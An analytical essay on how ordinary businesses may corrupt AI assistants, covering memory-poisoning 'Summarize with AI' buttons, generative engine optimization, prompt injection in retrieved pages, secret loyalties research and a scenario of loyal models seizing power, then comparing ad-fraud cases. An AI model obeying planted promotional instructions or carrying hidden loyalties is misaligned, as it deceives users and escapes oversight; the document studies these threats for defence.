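# Ordinary companies as a threat to the integrity of AI systems

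## What is AI integrity, and who might corrupt it?

A reader finishes an article on a company's website and clicks a button marked "Summarize with AI". The button opens the reader's own AI assistant with a request already typed in, to summarize the article and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves the second instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations about other things.

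Microsoft (2026) found that real businesses, not hackers or scammers, were behind every such button its security researchers examined. Work on AI security seldom considers such businesses and mostly concerns hostile states, terrorists, disloyal employees and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Several recent works together suggest that ordinary companies seeking sales, while staying within the law or close to it, may corrupt AI systems more than those rare attackers do.

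### Integrity as a security property

Practitioners group the aims of information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. Confidentiality means keeping secrets from unauthorized people, and availability means keeping a system running when its users need it. Integrity means that nobody changes data without authorization, and Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025) adds that every change should be verifiable throughout the data's life. Bruce Schneier, the security researcher who runs that blog, told the RSAC security conference in March 2026 that the field had neglected integrity for far too long, according to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026).

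*The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a narrow and a broad sense of integrity. In the narrow sense, data have integrity if nobody has tampered with them in storage or in transit. Deleting an allergy from a patient's medical record is an attack on integrity in this sense. In the broad sense, data have integrity if they are correct from collection to deletion, so an honest mistake is also a failure. The difference matters a good deal for advertising, because a fake product review that stays on a website exactly as its author posted it has integrity only in the narrow sense. One reader, Clive Robinson, objected in a comment on the essay that only the narrow sense should be called integrity. He argued that bad data that arrive unchanged have kept their integrity, and that whether the source told the truth is a separate problem.

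*AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines the integrity of AI systems as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise what a system outputs or does. This covers the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine its behaviour), the training data, and the infrastructure for training and running the model. The long-term case that worries Banerjee and Aarne most is a secret loyalty, in which a model has a concealed disposition to advance one particular actor's interests.

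It is unclear whether lawful promotion falls under that definition. A chair maker that publishes an accurate and flattering page about its chairs has not changed a model's weights or hidden anything, even if an assistant later quotes the page. If the same firm paid for forty forum posts by people posing as customers, the posts would be public but the payment would be secret. It is also hard to say whose authorization counts, because the forum's owner allows posts, the assistant's developer chose to search the forum, and the person asking about chairs knows about neither decision. The "Summarize with AI" button is even harder to classify, because the message is sent from the user's own account.

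*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines integrity violations by their result. One occurs when an attacker makes a system perform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. The attacker can do this through a web page the system reads, without modifying the system itself. A definition that fits commercial cases has to cover such indirect influence without treating every advertisement as an attack. On such a definition, AI integrity is the condition of an AI system whose weights, data, context (the text in front of the model as it answers) and outputs nobody has secretly or improperly altered. Much of the disagreement about commercial influence is over what counts as "improperly".

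### Where outside content gets in

Programmers write conventional software line by line, and a security tool can flag a changed line. A language model learns its behaviour from examples, so Banerjee and Aarne point out that a bad example may leave no obvious trace in the finished system. The model can also be attacked while in use. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's web page all arrive as text. Outsiders and business customers can add to that text, or to the model's training, in five main places.

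Pre-training data is the largest of these. The model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it scraped from the public web, including user-generated content such as Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles. Anyone who can publish online can therefore attempt data poisoning, which means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe one way to do this. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a domain on the list and replace its content. But attackers cannot control whether their text survives the developer's filters, gets into the next model or has the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne liken the method to "spray and pray".

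In post-training, developers use curated examples, ratings and graded tasks to turn the raw model into an assistant. Most of this material is private, so Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker would generally need an insider's access. They add in a footnote that outsiders could still influence a model trained on its users' reactions, by coaxing it into the answers they want and giving each one a thumbs-up. Developers may also gather examples and ratings from large numbers of people, which gives more people a chance to tamper with the data.

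The live web is far easier to reach. In retrieval-augmented generation, an assistant turns the question into a search, scores the documents it finds for relevance, and writes its answer from the best few (the top $k$). Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the trade of writing or placing online content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. GEO aims to influence the answer itself, whereas its forerunner, search engine optimization, aims for a high place in a list of links.

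Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, divide the work of GEO between two kinds of message. A "booster" $b$ has the job of getting retrieved. Its writer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \Pi(t)}[\text{Sim}(q, b)],$$

the expected similarity between the message and the questions $q$ that people are likely to ask about a topic $t$, subject to a limit on length. A "shifter" $c$ has the job of changing the answer once it is in front of the model. Its writer maximizes the expected value of $U(q,t;C(q))$, where $C(q)$ is the set of passages that the assistant keeps and $U$ measures how prominently the topic comes out. In their example a maker of office chairs hires a GEO firm to get its products into the answer to "What is the best office chair?" The firm would write boosters for many phrasings of that question, pair each with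 a shifter, and spread the pairs over outside platforms such as Reddit. Because the assistant reads only $k$ passages, a page in place $k+1$ has no effect at all, and a slight gain in its score can carry it from no influence to a great deal.

A retrieved page can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that an AI system finds in material it reads and treats as an instruction. An injection gives the model a command, such as "always recommend X", rather than the evidence that plain GEO supplies. One page can contain both, and models cannot reliably tell them apart.

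Many assistants save facts and preferences between conversations, so such a command can last if it enters that memory. Microsoft calls planting promotional instructions there "AI recommendation poisoning". The assistant then treats the planted instruction as the user's own preference until the user finds and deletes it. How well this works varies between assistants and has changed as their makers added protections.

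The remaining way to corrupt an AI system is through the company that deploys it. A bank or a shop that builds a product on someone else's model writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with whatever the customer types. Banerjee and Aarne mention the risk that an attacker replaces this prompt with a malicious one. A simpler possibility is that the shop itself instructs the assistant to push the shop's most profitable goods. The shop is authorized to write that instruction, and the customer never sees it.

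### Commercial actors

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what harm would follow. The adversary here is a commercial actor, meaning a business or someone it pays, that tries to change an AI system's behaviour to earn money and not to cause harm for its own sake. In the threat model of *VirusCascade* (2026), a study of attacks on AI shopping recommenders, the attacker is a merchant with an item to promote, or a third party working for that merchant. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, training data or prompts, and works only through the public interfaces open to every seller and user.

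Many commercial actors are also low-intensity adversaries. Each attempt by a low-intensity adversary takes few resources and little skill and has only a slight effect, but such adversaries matter because there are many of them. A company that installs a ready-made "Summarize with AI" plugin fits this description well. The merchant in *VirusCascade* fits it less well, since a stealthy attack on a recommender's evolving memory takes some skill. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a general computer security manual, includes a scale of adversary capability, on which a "low" adversary has limited resources, expertise and opportunities. The scale describes a single adversary and does not account for how many there are.

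Commercial actors often work through an intermediary, a firm between buyer and seller, such as an ad exchange, a review platform or a data vendor. Many intermediaries are paid by volume. The GEO firm in the office-chair example plays a similar role. Wen and colleagues explain that the parties' interests diverge. The user wants neutral advice, the platform wants good answers, the retailer wants visibility and sales, and the GEO firm works for the retailer.

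Much of this business is legal-adjacent, meaning lawful, of unsettled legality, or unlawful but seldom punished. Wen and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission requires paid advertisements to carry a clear label, but a user sees no label when an assistant restates a paid-for forum post in its own words. Wen and colleagues want policymakers to make clear that such undisclosed influence can be deceptive marketing. Google treats attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search engine as spam. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that the clarification of 15 May 2026 applied existing rules to AI answers and added no new ones. A site that breaks these rules risks losing its place in the search results, which can hurt a business but is not a legal penalty. The policy leaves Google to decide when optimization counts as manipulation.

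### Honest promotion, deceptive promotion and fraud

Wen and colleagues divide people who practise GEO into benign and malicious. They stress that both groups seek visibility in the answer. Benign practitioners stay truthful and verifiable, while malicious ones use fabricated statistics, fake endorsements or injected commands. These two categories are too few for judging integrity because they don't distinguish lying about a product from concealing who is speaking.

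Honest promotion makes true content easier to find and use, for example through clearer specifications or real citations. Deceptive promotion hides something the reader would want to know, above all that a seller is behind the message, even if its claims are accurate. Examples include the "Summarize with AI" button and a sincere customer's post that the brand paid for but did not disclose. Outright fraud invents facts, such as a clinical trial that never took place or a review by a buyer who does not exist. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested this kind of material on three commercial models that were recommending skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended the well-known brands every time. Authority-style marketing language, including made-up clinical evidence, was enough to break this pattern, an effect they put at 0.17 of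 a rating point.

Few would dispute that fraud damages an AI system's integrity, or that a clearer product page does not. People will disagree about deceptive promotion, and better fact-checking by the model does not settle the matter. Wen and colleagues observe that commercial optimization often works through accurate content that breaks no policy. A filter for falsehoods would not catch such content.

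### The argument as five claims

The case against ordinary companies comes from security researchers, academics who study GEO and general manuals on risk, and no single work contains all of it. It consists of five claims that need to be tested separately.

1. Such actors are numerous. Microsoft found 31 companies in sixty days of looking at links in email, which is a sign of spread in one channel and nothing like a census.

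2. It pays them. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026) predicts that optimizing for language models will be "big business", and Wen and colleagues point to multi-million-dollar funding rounds in the GEO market. Money going in does not prove that money comes out. When every brand in Chu and Hou's tests adopted the same strategy, the payoff to each, on their proxy measure, fell from 0.802 to 0.007. Brands that stayed out got no recommendations at all, so companies might keep paying merely to avoid disappearing.

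3. Their influence works. In *SafeGEO* (2026), a set of experiments covering 600 recommendation cases, GEO attacks raised the share of cases in which the target product reached the model's top three by as much as 83.2 percentage points. Making the model check the evidence for each candidate before ranking took back up to 39.2 points. Laboratory figures like these may flatter the attacker. In the academic studies that Wen and colleagues surveyed, the planted text was already among the candidates for retrieval, and a real seller has to get it there first. If that step usually fails, the first two claims could hold and GEO would still be a trade in snake oil.

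4. The harm adds up. NIST's risk guide accepts the principle that several moderate risks can aggregate to a higher one. Whether they do so here is less obvious, since rival promotions may cancel out, and a nudge towards one of two equally good moisturizers costs the buyer next to nothing. The full argument also says that ordinary companies do more damage than malicious attackers, which calls for at least a rough estimate of both.

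5. Threat models miss it. Taken literally this is false. NIST's guide lists competitors, suppliers, partners and customers as possible adversaries, and *VirusCascade* starts from a merchant. The claim has more force against work on the most advanced AI systems, where Banerjee and Aarne set financially motivated groups aside on the ground that corrupting AI integrity earns too little for the effort. That judgement contradicts the second claim, unless the two concern different attacks: tampering with a frontier model is hard, and posting on a forum is not.

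## Why do threat models rank commercial actors low?

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack in late 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the logins of engineers at a leading AI company, work out how the company filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with examples that get past the filters. The company's next coding agent then writes subtle security flaws into American software, but rarely enough that they pass for ordinary mistakes. Nobody at the company notices for nine months. By then banks, defence contractors and government agencies cannot tell which of their code is safe, and they have to rewrite years of it. A shopping assistant that favours one brand of office chair looks trivial by comparison, so people who plan for the worst case have good reason to address commercial actors later.

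### The ranking and the money

Banerjee and Aarne name four primary threat actors, chosen by weighing skill, resources and strategic incentives. They think nation-states are the most likely to attack, because states have the motive, the money and a record of sabotaging targets such as industrial control systems. States also risk retaliation, however, since the victim may trace the attack. Insiders, meaning employees and executives of AI companies, already have the access that a foreign government would have to steal. A misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, might tamper with its successor's training so that the successor shares its goals. Terrorist organizations have small budgets and modest skills, so Banerjee and Aarne expect them to try crude poisoning of public datasets and to succeed less often than states.

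Lack of skill cannot explain why companies are left off the list, since terrorists are on it. Banerjee and Aarne leave out cybercriminals and other financially motivated groups because, they say, corrupting an AI system offers "minimal financial returns" compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing a model's weights, and the payoff does not justify the technical sophistication required.

In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne consider an attacker who poisons the training of models that hedge funds use for economic analysis, so that they overrate certain shares. The attacker buys those shares first and profits as the biased advice spreads through the market. Banerjee and Aarne see several obstacles. Nobody can predict how much a model's output will affect trades, regulators watch for unusual activity, the attacker has to time the purchases to the attack, and simpler financial crimes take much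 less technical work.

This reasoning seems sound for criminal gangs. A gang that can break into an AI company could encrypt its files and demand a ransom, which would pay sooner than slightly biasing a model that the company may not release for months. But criminal gangs don't represent everyone who wants money. Banerjee and Aarne, discussing insiders, warn that an executive might secretly make a model serve personal ends, and they cite Theranos, the Volkswagen emissions fraud and Enron as precedents. In all three, a company's leaders deceived outsiders for commercial gain.

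### Secret loyalties and severity

Research on secret loyalties arrives at a similar ranking without relying on money. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that technical researchers should make these loyalties a priority. Its online summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, defines a loyalty as secret only if somebody caused it intentionally without disclosing it to operators, auditors or users. Kwon and colleagues call the beneficiary the principal. The trigger can range from a single password to any conversation that offers an opportunity, and the model's response can range from one fixed action to whatever would serve the principal best in the situation.

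The broadest kind could end in disaster, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from a research organization, describes the steps. AI systems take over nearly all the AI research at a company. A secretly loyal model among them tampers with the development of later models to give them the same loyalty. Eventually all the company's superintelligent systems serve the hidden principal, and they seize power. Forethought considers attacks by a foreign power with advanced hackers, an employee, a misaligned AI system or some combination of these. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* places the greatest risk with the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive who had replaced the staff with obedient AI systems could order the first step without any other person knowing. Even a very small chance of losing a government may outweigh a great many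 biased chair recommendations.

Forethought expected such attacks to become catastrophic only with AI much more capable than that of January 2026, at about the point where AI matches human experts in AI research. It still recommended starting early, mainly to give defenders time to develop their techniques. Forethought also guessed that black-box audits, in which testers question a model without seeing inside it, could probably still catch a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment from the same year in which Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into Qwen-2.5 models. Black-box audits with realistic access failed to tell these models from ordinary ones, and asking the models outright never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. This result strengthens the case for technical work on secret loyalties.

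Companies do appear in this literature, mostly in passing. Kwon and colleagues say in their summary that the principal could be a corporation, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on adapting existing defences, includes major corporations among the plausible principals. But the essay recommends especially thorough audits for loyalty to the actors most likely to appear in catastrophic scenarios, and its examples are nation-states, insiders and misaligned AI. It also notes that the list of plausible principals is long but finite, so testers can check a model for loyalty to each one. That could work for governments and the heads of AI companies, but it would work badly for ordinary companies because there are so many of them.

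Read literally, the definition covers some of what ordinary companies already do. The "Summarize with AI" button intentionally causes an assistant to favour a company, and the user may never find out. But this loyalty is very weak. It covers a narrow range of topics, only leads the assistant to recommend the company, and is stored in the assistant's saved memory, not in its weights.

Kwon and colleagues also argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company states openly, while secret ones need technical solutions. Under this division, regulators would handle advertising. But an assistant that repeats a forum post that someone paid for has no openly stated loyalty for a regulator to scrutinize.

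### Is steady bias easy to find?

Banerjee and Aarne also consider systematic bias, the sort of influence a company might want, the least concerning way to subvert a model. It doesn't depend on a trigger, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly prompting the model on sensitive topics. Their examples are political, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party. If the same holds for commerce, evaluators will be able to detect a model that always promotes one brand of chair.

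Suppose an untouched assistant recommends a certain chair in 30% of its answers and a tampered one recommends it in 33%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester needs about 3,800 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Software can collect that many answers cheaply, even if the tester has to repeat the test for desks and lamps.

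An assistant to use as a neutral baseline is harder to obtain, because even an untampered one may already favour well-known brands, as Chu and Hou's skincare tests showed. A tester who finds a tilt towards one brand has to work out whether it comes from tampering, the brand's fame or the quality of its product. A test before release also cannot cover web pages that companies write afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish finding a bias from removing it. They note that developers struggle to trace a bias to particular training examples, that subtle patterns often survive later training, and that people disagree about what neutrality is.

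### When does an attempt pay?

An actor who cares only about money has a reason to try when

$$qG > c + rF,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the attempt works, $G$ the gain if it does, $c$ the cost of trying, $r$ the chance of a penalty and $F$ the size of that penalty. NIST's risk guide has a rougher version in words: adversaries who do not expect to achieve their objectives will not start. The obstacles to the share-trading scheme fit the inequality neatly. The uncertain effect on trades lowers $q$, the regulators raise $r$, and the timing and technical work raise $c$. The possible gain is large, but so is everything set against it.

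A small firm that buys a GEO package for $500 and earns a margin of $50 on each sale breaks even at ten extra sales if penalties are negligible. If the package has a one-in-five chance of working, it has to bring fifty sales when it does work. A 1% chance of a $20,000 fine would add $200 to the expected cost and raise the break-even point from ten expected sales to fourteen. None of these figures would deter a business that already spends money on marketing.

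Actual prices can be much lower. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports packages from 9.9 yuan, less than two dollars, to several thousand yuan. At the lowest price, a company needs only a one-in-thirty-five chance of making a single $50 sale to cover the cost. Producing the content can also take little work. China's annual consumer-rights broadcast showed GEO software that wrote more than ten promotional articles about an invented product within minutes.

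The packages do not always work. One moving company paid several thousand yuan to a GEO firm that promised high rankings on several platforms. The firm had the company register several publishing accounts and post articles continually. After almost a month, the company still had zero visibility, and it had trouble getting a refund. A logistics company founded in 2024 found that its GEO firm had written about its tenth anniversary and a factory it did not have. These false claims could damage its reputation with customers.

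Buyers have difficulty estimating $q$. As 古廿 explains, an assistant's answer can change with the model, the wording of the question and the user's account, so a screenshot of a client in the top three may show only one lucky result. Buyers also get much of their information from the person selling the package. This weakens the claim that GEO is profitable for the companies that buy it, but it doesn't make attempts rare, because companies act on the gain they expect. The logistics company had heard customers say that they found it by asking an AI, and remarks like that can persuade many companies to buy a package.

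The comparison with ransomware is also misleading, because a chair maker's alternative to GEO is an advertisement. Wen and colleagues argue that firms can gain by placing promotion in seemingly neutral content instead of paying for a labelled placement. They expect adverse selection to follow, in which companies that hide their motives do better than those that advertise openly. Companies that kept advertising openly would then lose customers, which would give them a reason to hide their motives too.

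Banerjee and Aarne's judgement looks right for covert changes to a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, describes five levels of attacking operation. At the middle level, ten experienced security professionals spend several months and up to $1 million. If tampering with the weights took an operation of that size and had an even chance of success, the chair maker would need 40,000 extra sales from a success to break even, before counting the risk of prosecution. A giant corporation might sell that many chairs, but it would also have far more to lose if investigators traced the attack.

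Scraped training data falls in between. A company that already posts on forums to influence today's answers pays nothing more if a developer later collects the posts for training. With $c$ close to zero, even a tiny $q$ could satisfy the inequality. Poisoning doesn't always take a large team either. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher working alone weakened DeepSeek R1's safeguards with text in public code repositories. It would take experiments, not the payoff argument, to show whether ordinary marketing copy has any comparable effect on a trained model.

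### How other frameworks sort attackers

Some security frameworks don't rank actors. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques, and RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights, describes MITRE's ATLAS as playing a similar role for AI. Other frameworks sort attackers by their relationship to the victim or by their resources, and the choice of criterion affects where a company is placed.

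Under the heading of organizations, NIST's guide lists competitors, suppliers, partners and customers as possible adversaries, all of which have some relationship with the victim. For an AI developer, a data vendor is a supplier and a bank that builds on the model is a customer. A chair maker that pays for forum posts may have no relationship with the developer, so it fits the general heading but none of the four examples.

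Under the guide, assessors then score each adversary for capability, intent and targeting. The chair maker does not fit even the lowest score for intent, which describes an adversary who wants to "usurp, disrupt, or deface" an organization's computing resources. It wants the assistant to run well and attract as many shoppers as possible. It would also score very low on targeting, since it does not care which company's assistant recommends its chairs. NIST advises assessors not to expect attacks from adversaries who are not actively targeting specific organizations or their business functions. An assessor could therefore list companies as adversaries, follow the instructions and conclude that they will not attack.

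The rule for combining likelihoods is a further choice that could reverse that result. NIST has assessors estimate how likely an attempt is and how likely it is to cause harm, then combine the two estimates by a rule they choose. With GEO, some attempt is almost certain, but any single attempt will probably do little. The overall likelihood will therefore be high if the assessor takes the higher value and low if the assessor takes the lower one. NIST permits both rules and asks only that the organization state its choice.

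RAND's five levels are based on the resources behind a single operation. The lowest covers one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000, and the highest covers a thousand experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. The $500 GEO package's budget would put it at the lowest level, with hobbyist hackers. Businesses appear more clearly at the middle level, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list industrial espionage organizations alongside criminal hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. Espionage is a natural commercial crime to include because both RAND reports are about theft, of model weights in the 2024 report and of the know-how behind AI systems in the 2026 report.

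RAND excludes the poisoning of training data, and prompt injection that does not lead to code execution, because these are less likely to be part of a theft. Its low ranking of small spenders therefore does not measure their ability to influence answers. RAND also explains that its feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that experts thought several methods, including social engineering and the use of exposed credentials, were feasible even for the weakest attackers. These methods rely mainly on the defender's mistakes and need little technical skill.

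Planning around the strongest attacker is practical when the threat is theft. Each of RAND's levels includes the capacities of the levels below it, and weaker attackers have to get past the same defences as stronger ones, so a company that can keep a foreign intelligence service away from its weights can also keep out a hobbyist. This reasoning doesn't cover a paid-for forum post, because the assistant retrieves it from a public website in the normal course of answering a question.

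## What does advertising fraud show?

Online advertising faced cheap, repeated cheating for money long before anyone tried to influence an AI assistant. The systems that buy ads depend on strangers' claims about where an ad will appear and who will see it, much as an assistant depends on strangers' web pages. Prosecutors, litigants and auditors have quantified some of the cheating.

### How an automated ad is bought

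Suppose a chair maker wants to advertise on news sites. *The Devil is in the Details* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes the chain of companies involved, which works roughly as follows.

1. The chair maker, or its agency, gives a budget to a demand-side platform (DSP), which bids for ad space. The DSP charges a fee, and often more for data about the audience.
2. Someone opens a page on a news site. The site's owner, the publisher, sells its ad space through a supply-side platform (SSP), which sends out a bid request naming the page and describing the visitor.
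3. An ad exchange passes the request to many DSPs and runs an auction in a fraction of a second. The exchange and the SSP are often the same company, which keeps a share of the price.
4. The publisher receives what is left. If it sells through a reseller, a firm that handles ad space for many sites, the reseller takes a share first.

Cheating can occur at several points. The visitor may be a program, so no human sees the ad. The bid request may name a respected newspaper when the ad is going to a blank page. The account that collects the money may also serve sites unrelated to its approved owner.

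Advertisers may pay per thousand views, per click, per sales lead or per purchase. Augustine Fou, a researcher who sells an ad analytics tool, describes how each payment method can be cheated in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call with Dr. Augustine Fou on Ad Fraud* (2025). Bots can load pages to generate views, click on ads, and fill in forms to generate leads. Where advertisers pay per purchase, a fraudster claims credit for a sale that would have happened anyway.

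### Methbot and 3ve

Aleksandr Zhukov's operation, Methbot, faked both the visitors and the pages. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, Zhukov ran a purported ad network from September 2014 to December 2016, which other networks paid to place video ads on websites. He instead rented more than 2,000 servers and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages, which he passed off as pages from over 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times. The servers simulated mouse movements, stopped videos halfway and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. Businesses paid more than $7 million for ads that no human saw.

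A second ring, 3ve, ran hidden browsers on more than 1.7 million infected computers without their owners' knowledge, according to the same office's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. Papadogiannakis and colleagues add that it used over 60,000 seller accounts. The ring faked billions of ad views for a total of about $29 million, or at most a cent or two per view. The office's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* reports that by May 2022, two of the three men accused of running 3ve had pleaded guilty and the third was still at large. Recovering the proceeds targets the profit from cheating, as payment controls do with spam.

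Both rings were criminal gangs, very different from a moving company that buys a GEO package. But they posed as ordinary ad networks, and real ad networks did business with them for more than two years.

### What ads.txt fixed, and how sellers got round it

Methbot could offer space on The New York Times because buyers had no easy way to check who was entitled to sell it. To address this, IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, introduced ads.txt, a text file that a publisher places on its website to list every account allowed to sell its ad space. Each line names the advertising system and the account number, and marks the account DIRECT if the publisher controls it or RESELLER if someone else does. A DSP offered space on the newspaper's site can look for the seller's account in the newspaper's file, where it would not find Methbot's.

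This stops the simplest disguises if DSPs check the file and refuse unlisted sellers. It does not stop a site from listing somebody else's account. Papadogiannakis and colleagues imagine a bookshop that passes Google's review and gets an account. Advertisers avoid a certain misinformation site, so that site pays the bookshop a small fee to list the bookshop's account number in its own file. Money from ads on both sites then goes into one account, and the advertisers cannot tell which site they have paid for. Such an arrangement between unrelated sites is called a dark pool.

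To measure the practice, Papadogiannakis and colleagues crawled almost 7 million websites in February 2023 and retrieved valid ads.txt files from 456,971 of them. They looked only at DIRECT accounts, because a reseller's account is supposed to serve many sites, and found 185,535 that were listed on more than one site. One owner may legitimately use the same account for all its sites, so they searched domain registrations and identified the owners of 3,981 sites. These sites formed many pools because a single site can list hundreds of accounts. Almost 15,000 of the pools were dark, meaning they contained sites with different owners. Of the pools that included a known piracy site, 82% were dark.

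Papadogiannakis and colleagues regard 15,000 as a minimum, since most registrations hide the owner. But it may include some overcounting, because two subsidiaries of one company could register under different names and count as unrelated. A shared account number also doesn't prove that money changed hands, because a site that copies a number without the account holder's agreement earns nothing from it.

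Resellers appear to be behind many of the largest pools. One account marked DIRECT appeared on 42,412 websites and belonged to an intermediary, 33Across. Papadogiannakis and colleagues infer that some resellers give clients their own account numbers and have the clients mark them DIRECT. They also found 33 ad networks that other networks had listed as publishers, a label that attracts advertisers who want to avoid middlemen. Some of these listings may be mistakes, but when they repeated the crawl seven months later, they found 37 such networks.

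These practices are much closer to legal business than Methbot was. A mislabelled line in a text file breaks a voluntary standard, and the visits it helps to sell may be real. The potential ad revenue that Papadogiannakis and colleagues could estimate was also modest, at about $5.3 million a year for 146 client sites of the disguised networks.

### Uber's riders

Uber's dispute over its app advertising involved real companies and real customers. In 2017, Kevin Frisch, then Uber's head of performance marketing, received complaints about Uber ads on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, although he had cancelled them there. As Birmingham recounts in *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*, Frisch switched off every network that might be responsible, accounting for about a tenth of the budget, and the number of new riders did not fall. He then cut $100 million from annual spending of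 $150 million and saw almost no change in installs.

Uber paid when a new rider took a first trip, so ad networks could not cheat it with bots. Frisch said that some networks instead ran phone apps, such as battery savers, that monitored what the user did. When someone searched for Uber in the app store, the network's app faked a click on an Uber ad, and the network then claimed a fee of perhaps $20 for a rider who would have signed up anyway. The $100 million does not measure this fraud, because a real ad is also useless when shown to someone who has already decided to install Uber.

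The lawsuits established less than Frisch's account suggests. Uber sued its agency, Fetch, in 2017, and Marketing Dive reported that it sought at least $40 million. Uber withdrew the suit the next year, according to AdExchanger's *Is Uber's new ad fraud lawsuit futile or game changing*. Phunware, an ad network that Fetch had hired, sued Uber over about $3 million in unpaid invoices, and Uber countersued for up to $17 million. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that Phunware reported large numbers of fake clicks to take credit for installs, used a script to insert false app names into placement reports, and kept volume rebates that it owed to Uber.

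These allegations never went to trial. Reed Smith (2021), Uber's law firm, says that the court entered a default judgment because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including the files of an employee who had investigated the fraud. The parties then settled. Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2021) records that the company and its insurer paid Uber $6 million, and that both sides denied any wrongdoing.

### Where a dollar goes

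The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body for companies that buy advertising, has traced spending through the ad supply chain since 2023. Its first study covered $123 million spent by 21 marketers. The ANA found that 36 cents of each dollar that entered a demand-side platform (DSP) effectively reached the consumer.

ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for the first quarter of 2026, using records of individual ads that 66 marketers bought for $160 million. It splits the marketers into two halves by how much of their money bought ads of acceptable quality.

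| Cents from each dollar | Worse-performing half | Better-performing half |
|---|---|---|
| DSP's platform fee | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Audience data | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Other DSP charges | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| SSP's fee | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Seller's revenue | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| – of which, ads nobody could measure | 21.4 | 8.1 |
| – of which, ads not in view | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| – of which, ads on sites made only to carry ads | 0.8 | 1.1 |
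| – of which, detected fake traffic | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| – of which, ads of acceptable quality | 32.1 | 54.0 |

A chair maker in the worse half of advertisers pays 29.5 cents of each advertising dollar in platform and data costs, before any agency fee. The seller of the ad space gets the other 70.5 cents, and more than half of that pays for ads that fail the ANA's tests. The ANA still counts that money as the seller's revenue. Detected fake traffic accounts for a fifth of a cent of the dollar.

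ANA (2026) reported that in the second quarter a record 45.1 cents of each dollar reached acceptable ads, while 27.2 cents went to transaction costs and 0.1 cents to fake traffic. The worse-performing marketers paid less per thousand ads than the better ones ($6.55 against $7.90) but more per thousand acceptable ads ($13.80 against $11.94). In the first quarter they had paid more on both measures, so an advertiser could not have identified which ads to avoid from price alone. The marketers volunteer their records, and companies that do so probably watch their spending more closely than most.

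### Why the loss estimates disagree

The ANA's 0.1% is hard to reconcile with more widely cited figures. *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell, reports that experts' estimates of the fraud in 2017 range from $6.5 billion to $65 billion. That is 3% to 31% of the $209 billion spent on digital ads worldwide that year.

Some of the disagreement is over what to count. ANA (2025) put the worldwide loss at $26.8 billion a year, but it was counting inefficiency, which includes real ads that loaded out of sight. Calling all of that fraud inflates the estimate. Estimates for a single scheme can also differ widely. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* says Methbot could sell $3 million to $5 million of ads a day. At that rate, it would have passed the prosecutors' total of $7 million within three days, and it ran for over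 two years.

The other difficulty is that successful fakes look like genuine traffic. Fou says that verification firms, which advertisers pay to check for bots, reported about 1% fake traffic for nine years, and that this may be only the share they can catch. He says marketers found the figure convenient because they could show it to their bosses and keep spending. Fou sells a rival product, and larger estimates help him sell it. CHEQ's *10 crucial lessons from the 6m Uber ad fraud settlement* says that ad fraud has become a bigger business than credit card fraud, but CHEQ also sells protection against fraud. The sums in the court cases are much smaller and more reliable, but they cover only the people who got caught.

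### Do intermediaries look for cheating?

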